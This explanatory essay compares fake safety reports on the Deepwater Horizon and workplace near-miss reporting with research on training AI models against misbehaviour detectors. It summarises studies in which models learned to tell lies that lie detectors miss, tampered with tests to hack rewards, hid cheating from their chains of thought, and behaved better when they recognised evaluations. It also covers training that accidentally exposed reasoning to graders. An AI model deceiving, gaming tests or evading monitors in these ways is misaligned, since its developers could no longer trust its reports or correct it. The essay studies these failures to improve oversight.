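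The New York Times published the confidential findings that July. Behreandt (2010), writing in an opinion magazine, quotes the newspaper as reporting that many workers on the Deepwater Horizon "entered fake data to try to circumvent the system". The system was START (See, Think, Act, Reinforce, Track), Transocean's programme for tracking safety observations, and most of the workers thought it counterproductive. Lloyd's Register concluded that the fake data had distorted the company's view of safety on the rig. Other outlets took their accounts from the newspaper's article, so their agreement does not independently confirm the findings.

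Parker Waichman, a law firm, attributes the fake entries to fear. Only about half of the workers interviewed felt safe from reprisals if they reported actions that might lead to a risky situation. Energy Voice reports that nearly 40% of those interviewed on the four rigs said the company usually investigated problems only to assign blame. A frightened worker might invent a harmless entry to look cooperative without getting a colleague into trouble. A quota could add to this pressure, but the survey is not evidence that a quota caused it.

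British inspectors had also found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" on four Transocean rigs in the North Sea, although they praised the company's training, according to SHP Online's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. This supports the account of workers' fear but not the claim about fake entries. A commentator in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* defended START as a programme recognised across the industry, but even a respected programme can collect false data if people are afraid to use it honestly.

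"Many workers" is also too vague to give a rate of invention, since it could mean one worker in ten or most of the crew. There is no count from the British construction project either, so the quantitative evidence on invented reports is thin. A researcher with access to a company's database could at least look for signs of them, such as bursts of near-identical cards just before a weekly deadline.

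The fake entries are also easy to mistake for causes of the disaster, which killed 11 people and injured 17. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examines what happened as the crew prepared to leave the well temporarily. BP, whose well it was, and Transocean had changed the plan several times without first assessing the hazards. During a pressure test, fluid the crew had pumped in probably plugged one of the lines they were using. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that some of the cement may have been too weak to withstand the pressure during the test.

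Fake observation cards did not cause any of these problems. They could have made managers think too well of the rig, but the crew would not have learned about the cement from honest cards about hard hats and handrails either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012), investigators found that both companies had already had near misses with lessons that could have helped at Macondo. The companies needed to learn from those few events more than they needed extra cards.

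### Organisations where reports rose and accidents fell

Encouraging reports may still be worthwhile, since several organisations have had fewer accidents as reporting increased. *Near Miss and Interventions* (Cooling, 2017), a master's dissertation at the University of Hull, cites a 1999 study by Jones and colleagues in which an organisation's accidents fell while it concentrated on near misses and rose again when it relaxed. The later rise strengthens the evidence that this focus reduced accidents, because a long-term improvement in equipment would not have reversed. But managers who stop asking about near misses have probably relaxed about safety in other ways too, which could also explain the rise.

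Khatsuriya and Gaur (2025) surveyed 475 people at 18 Indian construction sites for *Perceived effectiveness of near-miss reporting on proactive safety performance in construction*, and 84.5% said that near-miss reporting helped prevent accidents. All the sites already used near-miss reporting, and the respondents were volunteers. In five years of records from three sites, accident rates tended to be lower when near-miss reporting was higher. With so few sites, a general improvement in safety management could easily have produced both trends.

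*Safety On A Drilling Rig* (Henson, 2013) describes a larger change on the Maersk Developer, another rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew submitted 512 observation cards in November 2009 and 2,860 in December 2011, about 16 for each person the rig could hold. Recordable injuries fell from 10.93 per million hours worked in 2009 to 1.35 in 2012.

Two-thirds of the additional cards praised safe work. Such cards are easy to write and unlikely to offend anybody. But the crew also filed roughly three times as many cards on unsafe acts and conditions, up from 326 to 968.

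The injury rates are less impressive than they look because they are based on so few injuries. If 180 people worked 12 hours a day, a rate of 10.93 over the last four months of 2009 would mean about three injuries, and a rate of 1.35 over a full year would mean about one. Luck could explain much of that difference. The rig was also new in 2009, its crew changed considerably over the period, and drilling stopped for six months after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Henson had worked for the rig's owner and admired the crew, which may have made him readier to credit their safety culture.

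### Did the fixes reduce the injuries?

Cooling saw part of a large organisation, under pressure from a client, ask each employee for roughly one report of a near miss or hazard a day. Reports rose sharply and several measures of injury improved, although the organisation seemed to have fixed little. This gave him reason to suspect that fixing the reported hazards is not the only way reports reduce accidents, and that even a worthless report might do some good.

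Employees who look for hazards every day may become more careful, and managers who expect criticism may supervise more closely. People may also have fixed hazards without recording the fixes. Some of the improvement may have come from injuries going unreported.

Cooling studied a large British construction company that published its reporting totals in a monthly league table. In 2016, near-miss reports rose by 41% and observation reports, which covered hazards and good practice, rose by 63%, even though employees and contractors worked almost 5% fewer hours.

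| Measure | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | — | 14,562 | 20,585 |
| Observation reports | — | 74,375 | 121,282 |
| Lost-time injury rate | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Accident rate | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Rate of accidents causing more than seven days' absence | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Incidents that could have killed somebody | 128 | 120 | 92 |
| Deaths | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Every measure of harm improved in 2016, but the injury and accident rates had already fallen the year before. The lost-time injury rate fell by 11% in 2015 and 19% in 2016, while the rate of accidents causing more than a week's absence fell by about 24% and then 15%. If the lost-time rate had fallen by another 11% in 2016, it would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.26. Assuming the rate is per 100,000 hours, the difference is about 20 injuries out of more than 200, which could easily be due to chance.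 The company also began executive site visits and quarterly safety campaigns that year, and combined its behavioural safety programmes into one.

Some of the extra near-miss reports described potentially serious events. Staff rated reports by how much harm the event could have caused, and the number that could have caused lost time or a major injury rose from 2,630 to 4,010. Reports of events that could have caused only a minor injury rose by 3%. But the number with no rating almost tripled, from 2,287 to 6,618, which accounts for 72% of the total increase. Staff may not have bothered to rate the trivial ones, or they may have fallen behind on rating.

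Cooling then tried to find out how many reports had led to a fix. Local projects kept 82% of the observations on their own spreadsheets and sent only the totals to head office. Of the roughly 22,400 in the central database, 6.8% had an entry for corrective action. For near misses, injuries and other incidents combined, the database listed only 302 actions for the year, and 116 were overdue.

Most hazards may have been fixed despite these gaps in the records, because a foreman who moves a cable out of a walkway may not record it. But the gaps prevented Cooling from testing whether the fixes had reduced injuries, and he concluded that the evidence was insufficient. With better records, he could have compared projects where reporting had risen by similar amounts but managers had fixed different proportions of the hazards. If injuries had fallen mainly where managers fixed more, the fixes would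 be the more likely explanation. If injuries had fallen equally everywhere, the extra attention to safety or a change that affected the whole company would be more likely.

He also surveyed 67 people on projects where reporting had increased. About 70% thought the company's fixes were effective, and 84% said reporting made them think more about hazards, which supports both explanations. But most respondents were supervisors or managers, who had filed an average of 4.7 near-miss reports each in the past year. The construction workers averaged 1.1, and their most common answer was zero. A company can therefore collect many more reports without hearing much more from the people who do the most dangerous work.

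Fixing hazards could plausibly have stopped objects from falling on Henson's rig. After several heavy objects had fallen, managers asked the crew in January 2010 to look for anything else that might fall. Five objects fell that month. In February the crew reported 72 potential falling objects, and nothing fell. If the crew secured those objects, they removed the hazard directly. But one month is a short test, because the rig had averaged two dangerous drops a month since November, and at that rate about one month in seven would have none by chance.

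## Does training an AI model against a detector remove the misbehaviour or only the alarm?

The rig's managers could check the crew's reports against the number of objects that fell, but developers of AI models often have no such check. They may suspect that a model sometimes lies or cheats, yet for most of its answers they have only the score from a detector, a classifier that scans the model's output, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. If they train the model partly to get a low score, the score will probably fall, and they will need to know why.

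Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, software gives each answer a numerical reward, and the training adjusts the model so that answers like the well-rewarded ones become more likely. Taken too far, this can leave a model producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the same model at an earlier stage. The training then maximises

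$$J = R - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Now suppose the developer also subtracts something from the reward whenever a lie detector flags an answer. Leaving out false alarms,

flagged answers = lies × true positive rate

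If a model lies in 500 of 1,000 answers and the detector catches 80% of the lies, the developer sees 400 flags. If training cuts the flags to 40, the model may now tell 50 lies, of which the detector still catches 80%, or 800, of which it catches 5%. The equation is the same as for injury counts, with the true positive rate in place of the reporting share, and the developer can't tell from the number of flags alone which term has changed.

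### Rewarding lies that go undetected

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of the two happens and when. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable material to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that there was one. A lie here means an answer that contradicts the background facts, whatever the model intends.

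The experiment imitates a developer with two kinds of human rater. Cheap raters don't know the facts and prefer the lie because it sounds better. Expensive raters find out the truth, but the developer can only afford to have them review what the detector flags. An undetected lie is worth +2, a truthful answer +1 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters by turning these values into noisy preferences, so that an undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie seldom did.

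Cundy and Gleave fitted the detector, a simple statistical classifier that read the model's internal activity, on 5% of the examples. When set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of truthful answers, it caught about 68% of lies. At 1%, it caught about 91%, and catching more than 99% meant false alarms on over 10% of truthful answers. A developer who pays for every review therefore has a reason to choose a setting with fewer false alarms, which misses more lies.

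They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), in two ways. The first, GRPO, is on-policy, which means the model learns from answers it writes itself. It writes eight answers to a question, a separate reward model trained on the raters' preferences scores them, and training favours the answers that score above the average of the eight. The second, DPO, is off-policy, which means the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset.

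With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. Elsewhere the paper gives this threshold as about 70% or 60%, so the exact figure matters less than how abrupt the change was. A model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers, compared with 8% for a model trained with a detector that caught 95%.

Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse. That is much lower than 93%, but the original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, partly because some of the background facts described an assistant that outsiders were forcing to lie. At the upper end of that range, then, DPO left the model about as deceptive as before. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were lies and agreed with human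 labels 91% of the time. Errors of that size could account for the difference between 8% and 15%, but not the difference between 8% and 93%.

The KL penalty, set by the coefficient $\beta$, also made a large difference. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, GRPO produced about 90% undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised $\beta$. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

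Training had not completely removed the warning signal, even in the most deceptive models. In the model that lied in 93% of its answers, almost all the lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A developer could still have caught many of them by lowering the threshold, but this would also have caused more false alarms.

### Why lying paid when it should not have

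A simple calculation says that none of the detectors in the last few paragraphs should have produced a liar. If a detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average lie earns

$$-1 \times t + 2 \times (1 - t) = 2 - 3t$$

An honest answer always receives a reward of 1, so lying is worse on average once the true positive rate $t$ exceeds one third. The average reward for a lie is 0.29 when $t$ is 57% and −0.4 when it is 80%.

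The same calculation shows why a developer would want a detector. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie and the developer can afford to have experts review 15% of answers. If the experts choose answers at random, they catch 15% of the lies, and a lie receives an average reward of 1.55, more than a truthful answer does. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, roughly the same number of reviews would be enough both to build a detector that catches 80% of lies and to check every answer it flags.

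But the formula applies only if the model's lies stay the same. Cundy and Gleave measured the true positive rate on the lies in their dataset, and training changes which lies the model tells. Suppose the model writes four truthful answers to a question and four lies, and the detector catches three of the lies. The average reward of the eight answers is 0.375. Each truthful answer scores 0.625 above that average and the undetected lie scores 1.625 above it, so training favours the undetected lie most, even though the four lies averaged −0.25. After many rounds of training, the detector may miss most of the model's remaining lies. If it catches only 10% of the remaining lies, the average lie earns 1.7. The rate measured on the dataset is then out of date, like a reporting share measured before a company introduced its bonus.

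A detector that catches 95% of lies worked surprisingly well, given that a lie that escapes it still earns twice as much reward as the truth. In this set-up, the model can learn to tell lies that escape detection only if the reward model can recognise them, and the reward model learns from examples. The part of the dataset used for this training contains 58,500 lies. A detector that catches 60% of them leaves about 23,400 undetected, while one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900, mixed in with far more detected ones.

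Cundy and Gleave measured how well a more capable version of the reward model picked out the undetected lies. It recognised about 70% of them when the detector's true positive rate was about 60%, about 35% when the rate was 88%, and hardly any when the rate was close to 100%. They doubt that this fully explains how often the model deceived, because as the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, while the share of deceptive answers jumped from about 25% to about 90%.

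A tipping point may explain some of the jump. If the reward model gives a lie a probability $p$ of going undetected, the lie's expected reward is $3p - 1$, which exceeds the reward for telling the truth only when $p$ is above two thirds. A modest improvement in the reward model could raise $p$ above two thirds for many lies at once, and training would then reinforce them.

If so, some of the honest models were honest because their reward models had too few examples to learn from. The results with a more capable reward model fit this account, since a detector then had to catch more than about 75% of lies to produce an honest model, up from about 60% with the ordinary one. DPO probably did better for a related reason. The model never tries out its own answers in DPO, so it gets no feedback on which of its lies go undetected.

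The KL penalty instead discourages lies by reducing the reward as the model drifts from the reference model. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth. With $\beta$ at 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual setting, that advantage disappears if the lie requires 10 more units of drift than the truth. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it would take 100. The penalty resembles the audit of the clinic's files in the invented example of the crew, but it depends on the reference model being fairly honest. If the reference model often lied, the penalty would make it harder to train the lying away.

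Raising the detection rate can also increase deception if nobody reviews the flags. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave automatically gave every flagged answer a reward of −1, including truthful answers flagged by mistake. The models were mostly honest when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, but deception increased again above 90%, where false alarms became common. Much of that increase seems to come from one model.

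### Detectors that make random mistakes

If the model benefits from lying because it adapts to a pattern in the detector's mistakes, the simple calculation should work for a detector whose mistakes have no pattern. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a similar test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward by tampering with the tests. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Some of their detectors were real, and they simulated others by flipping the correct label at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases.

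Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed the hacking and improved the model's programming at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues calculate that with the simulated 90% detector, hacking earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Hacking earned 3.5 before any penalty, so the 0.8 is consistent with a penalty of 3 applied nine times out of ten. Honest attempts earned more even though they succeeded only about 35% of the time and sometimes set off false alarms, and the results after training were in line with this comparison. With the real detectors, most of the ten runs ended in reward hacking.

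A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform as part of the reward. Wong and colleagues found the same when they used four AI models as judges. All four scored similarly on a test beforehand, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43% on the model's answers, the accuracy of the other three judges, which had played no part in the training, dropped too, by 30% to 34%.

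They also varied the size of the penalty. Small or rare penalties did not reduce hacking. Larger ones did, but they also tended to make a probe (a detector that reads internal activity) less reliable on the trained model. At the heaviest setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Some models that did not hack had still learned to lower the probe's score, so training can weaken the detector even when the model's behaviour stays acceptable.

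### The same score with very different amounts of cheating

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) asked what a developer can conclude from a low monitor score at the end of training, and whether the score separates runs that went well from runs that went badly. By their account, OpenAI researchers had already shown in 2025 that penalising signs of cheating in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can remove the signs faster than the cheating.

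The researchers used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of short Python problems. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the reward, and two hidden ones. An answer that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as reward hacking, and in most such cases the program contained the answer to the visible test. There were three detectors. One was a probe of the model's internal activity. The other two estimated how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, on the theory that a cheating model has its answer ready from the start. One of these checked the reasoning at five points and the other at one.

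Each detector was used in three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The table sorts 128 answers from each model at the end of training. The answers it doesn't count failed the visible test.

| Detector in the reward | Median score of the detector | Reward hacking (runs 1, 2, 3) | Passed every test (runs 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | — | 98% | 0% |
| Probe of internal activity | Near zero throughout training | 95%, 97%, 96% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
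| Early answer, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% | 42%, 1%, 3% |
| Early answer, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% | 1%, 30%, 34% |

All six runs with the early-answer detectors finished with a median score of zero, yet the share of reward hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. Average scores were no more informative, since among the three runs with the one-point detector, the one with 93% hacking had the lowest average.

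The probe's results have a different explanation. Zhou and Tao had tested it at the end of the model's program, but during training the software read it later, after an extra exchange had been added to the conversation. At that point the probe gave a score of about one billionth from the first recorded step, whatever the model did. These three runs don't establish whether a working probe would have reduced cheating, but they show that a detector can pass its test, then be useless because of how it is connected, and still produce a score that looks like a success.

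The other two detectors may have helped. In the three runs with little hacking, 70% to 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones. Zhou and Tao read 90 of the failures from these runs and judged that 88 were real attempts at a solution. If the probe runs count as having no detector, hacking took over in all four runs without a working detector and in three of the six with one. But even if the detectors made no difference, there was a one-in-six chance that all three runs with little hacking would be among those six.

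Zhou and Tao say that three runs per detector show only that both outcomes can occur with the same score, not how often each occurs. Hacking might also have increased later in the low-hacking runs, since training stopped after 120 steps and hacking took over in one of the other runs only at step 96.

The conditions also made failure more likely. Zhou and Tao set $\beta$ at 0.0001, a thousandth of Cundy and Gleave's usual value, although differences in the rewards mean the two figures are not strictly comparable. They note that earlier experiments with a similar set-up produced honest models when the KL penalty and the detector's penalty were both high enough. Their detectors were also fairly weak. Given one cheating answer and one that passed every test, the detectors scored the cheating one higher only 73% to 78% of the time, compared with more than 99% for Cundy and Gleave's lie detector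 on its own task. The way Zhou and Tao calculated the penalty also made a near-zero score easy to reach.

### Training that changed the behaviour

Under other conditions, training against a detector has improved a model's behaviour and left the warning signal usable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters directly to lower probe scores. In the harmfulness experiments with fixed probes, however, the scores fell but the models went on giving harmful answers, consistent with Goodhart's law.

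The researchers then updated the probes after every training step, using the model's current internal activity on the same labelled examples. Harmful answers fell substantially. Honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. New probes fitted after training still separated harmful from harmless answers about as well as before (0.85 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and honest from dishonest ones almost perfectly (0.98 to 0.99).

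This is the most favourable of these results for anyone who hopes to use detectors in training, though the results on honesty are more convincing than those on harmful answers. Models that had stopped giving harmful answers explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. Many of their other answers were disrupted text, which is harmless but not what a developer would want. The honest answers were coherent and relevant. The honesty scores are based on 100 questions and seem to come from the saved version of each model that did best on those same questions, so they may be slightly too high.

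These models learned from their own answers, as Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models did, so a good result does not require off-policy training. A detector that is updated as the model changes may also work, but updating it requires reliable labels.

Some weak evidence also supports off-policy training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used probes to choose the less toxic of several answers and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the choices with DPO. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to about 14%, and the probes remained accurate. With 100 test questions and a single run, this drop could be luck. Oddly, new probes worked less well on a model that Wehner and Fritz had trained with an ordinary text classifier, even though its training involved no probe.

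Headline figures can also exaggerate how much the model itself has changed. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reported 58% fewer false claims from a 12-billion-parameter model trained with probe scores as part of the reward. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. The other 48 came from a system that used probes to spot doubtful claims and had the model correct or withdraw them as it wrote. Users benefit from that system only while it is switched on. During training, the reward probes read the activity of the original model instead of the one being trained, so changes in the trained model's internal activity could not lower the probes' scores. The researchers work for Goodfire, a company that develops such methods.

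Wong and colleagues also got better results after changing their methods. They set the detectors to flag more answers and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, when the detector was a probe, discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. In a medical task where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, these changes reduced such agreement by 22 to 23 points compared with training without a detector. That brought it to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task about writing biographies, the improved judge cut the rate of invented facts by 86 points. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points because it missed about 70% of the invented facts that appeared during training.

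### What small models and artificial tasks can show

The models in these experiments had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems are far more capable. Small models are enough to show that a detector's score can fall to zero while cheating continues, and that training against a detector can also produce a more honest model. But the thresholds probably won't carry over. Training against a detector with a true positive rate of 90% was safe with Llama 3.1 8B, but it may not be safe with a more capable model.

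Cundy and Gleave can't say which way the threshold would move with larger models. Larger models seem easier to read, since their detector became slightly more accurate with each increase in size from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. But a larger reward model would need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. When they trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all three were mostly honest with detectors that caught over 90% of lies, and below that there was no clear trend with size. They also note that developers now tend to use weaker KL penalties when training reasoning models, which removes some of the protection they found.

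The tasks reward misbehaviour unusually well. In Cundy and Gleave's dataset, half the answers are lies, and an undetected lie always gets twice as much reward as the truth. In ordinary training, many lies would get no extra reward, and a model might rarely find one that did. Small changes to a task can also alter the results. When Wong and colleagues mixed easier problems into their programming task, the share of runs without a detector that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%.

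One advantage of artificial tasks over real ones is that the researchers know the right answers. Cundy and Gleave had the background facts, and Zhou and Tao had the hidden tests. A developer training a model to give legal advice or manage a project may have no such check for most of the model's answers. If Zhou and Tao had seen only the scores from their two early-answer detectors, they would have counted six successes out of six, including three models that cheated on about nine problems in ten.

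## Can a warning signal fade when no one trains against it?

Developers could avoid this problem by keeping their detectors out of training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives similar advice about chains of thought in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It recommends that, all else equal, developers not train a model's reasoning to look nice, because reasoning that no longer matches what the model does gives a detector little useful information.

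Following this advice may not be enough. Training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and a software error can let the reasoning affect the reward without anyone noticing. Test results can also improve more than behaviour does if the model recognises the tests or the tests cover too few situations.

### When training on answers changes the reasoning

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it admits to cheating in its answer, but does not score its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes two ways the reasoning may stop mentioning the cheating anyway.

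The first is generalisation. The same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so if it learns to make its answers look safe, it may start to write safe-looking reasoning too.

The second comes from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. The model writes its reasoning first and bases its answer on it, and the reward for the answer makes the whole text more or less likely. Suppose the answer admits the cheating 80% of the time when the reasoning mentions it, and 20% of the time when it does not. If each admission loses one point, attempts whose reasoning mentions the cheating lose 0.8 points on average, and the others lose 0.2. Training therefore favours reasoning that leaves the cheating out, even though nobody has read the reasoning. The cheating itself can continue, because training penalises only the admission.

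In principle, a developer could weaken the first effect by having separate models write the reasoning and the answer, and block the second by letting the penalty adjust only the text of the answer. The paper reports that its own two mitigations gave a better combination of monitorability (how well a detector can infer behaviour from the reasoning) and task performance than ordinary training did. The second effect almost certainly can occur, because it follows directly from the training method, but how much it has changed commercial models is much less clear.

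Reasoning can also be uninformative when the reward is wrong. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks. They trained each model once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a reward that contradicted them.

| Task | What the flawed reward paid for | Cheating with the correct reward | Cheating with the flawed reward |
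|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Favouring the one from Google's Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

(The 11% to 15% in the last row are probably ordinary mistakes, since a program that fails one test by accident also counts.)

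A detector that read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the cheating answers on average. Models cheated in an average of 87 out of 100 answers across the tasks, so at that rate the detector would flag about 16 of those 87. On the first task, models could reason mainly about how to stay within the length limit and then write three times the permitted length.

The signal didn't really fade in this experiment, because detection was poor throughout training while cheating became more common. A model can also cheat on these tasks without planning to, by rambling or preferring one company's style, so we can probably learn little from these results about schemes that take several steps to work out. Counting the words in the answers would have exposed the cheating on the first task.

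Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They collected attempts that had earned high and low rewards, had another model guess which behavior was being rewarded, and added the best guess to the prompt during training. Detection scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One model now wrote in its reasoning that it needed "to produce buggy solution". The remedy doesn't stop the cheating, but a developer who reads that sentence can tell that the reward needs fixing.

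A safeguard against one problem may make this one worse. A strong KL penalty kept Cundy and Gleave's models honest, but when Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained a model with the penalty on programming tasks, it learned to cheat while writing reasoning that did not match its output. The reasoning of a model trained without the penalty did match. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which did not cheat and so did not write about cheating. This finding compares only two runs, though, and the researchers describe their experiments as a small set.

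Some of this damage seems repairable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a final training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability.

### When graders see the reasoning by accident

Developers have also trained on reasoning they meant to leave alone. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes three incidents at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus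 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood praised OpenAI in its post for seeming to have avoided the problem. OpenAI then scanned its past training with a new automated system and found that it had made the same mistake. It had exposed the reasoning of several released models to graders, the AI models that score answers during training. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts by one of those released models, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

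Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence behind OpenAI's finding of no clear harm to monitorability. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, all but one of which affected more samples than the accidents had. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured in these experiments did not change substantially.

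Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused. It still worried about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had expressed a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader had marked it down each time. (Redwood's post gives ten times as many, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) The model could have learned to leave out such statements while its general monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

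The comparison of graders was also too coarse to detect a small effect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time merely because their instructions differ slightly, so an extra 1% of disagreement could go unnoticed. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected:

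1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion

Redwood thinks most experiments on how quickly training damages monitorability have used less than that. But the calculation gives an upper limit based on a guess, and the true effect could be zero. Redwood also says OpenAI's post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting, because some of the post's claims rest on evidence the company did not share.

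The exposure is well documented at both companies, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but he doubts the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning. If he is right, this spillover has done more damage than the accidents.

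The largest error affected 8% of samples, so someone who read 100 random samples of what the graders saw would have had about a one in 4,000 chance of missing it. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier error in Opus 4.6. For rarer errors, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in many samples and checking whether the reward changes.

Developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a new model could inherit uninformative reasoning even if no grader sees the new model's reasoning.

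### When the model recognises the test

A developer can also measure misbehaviour by giving the model a chance to misbehave and watching what it does. This doesn't require a detector, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations trained o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. They then measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising when they were being tested.

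A simple identity gives an idea of how much this could matter:

measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + share unrecognised × rate when unrecognised

Suppose o3 recognised none of the tests before training, and after training never acted covertly in a test it recognised. For recognition to explain the whole fall, o3 would have to recognise about 97% of the tests after training. If it recognised only half, recognition alone would have lowered the rate only to 6.5%, so the training must also have changed its behaviour. But recognition could still make the improvement look much larger than it was. If o3 recognised 90% of the tests, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean that it still acted covertly in 4% of the tests it took to be real situations. That is about a third of the rate before training, while the measured rate is about a thirtieth of it.

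Researchers can test for this by editing a model's reasoning. When the model has written that it is probably being tested, they delete that remark or replace it with one saying the situation is real, then let the model continue. If covert actions become more common, the awareness was reducing them. OpenAI has since acknowledged that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This supports the warning about o3 but doesn't show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from awareness.

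Apollo had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

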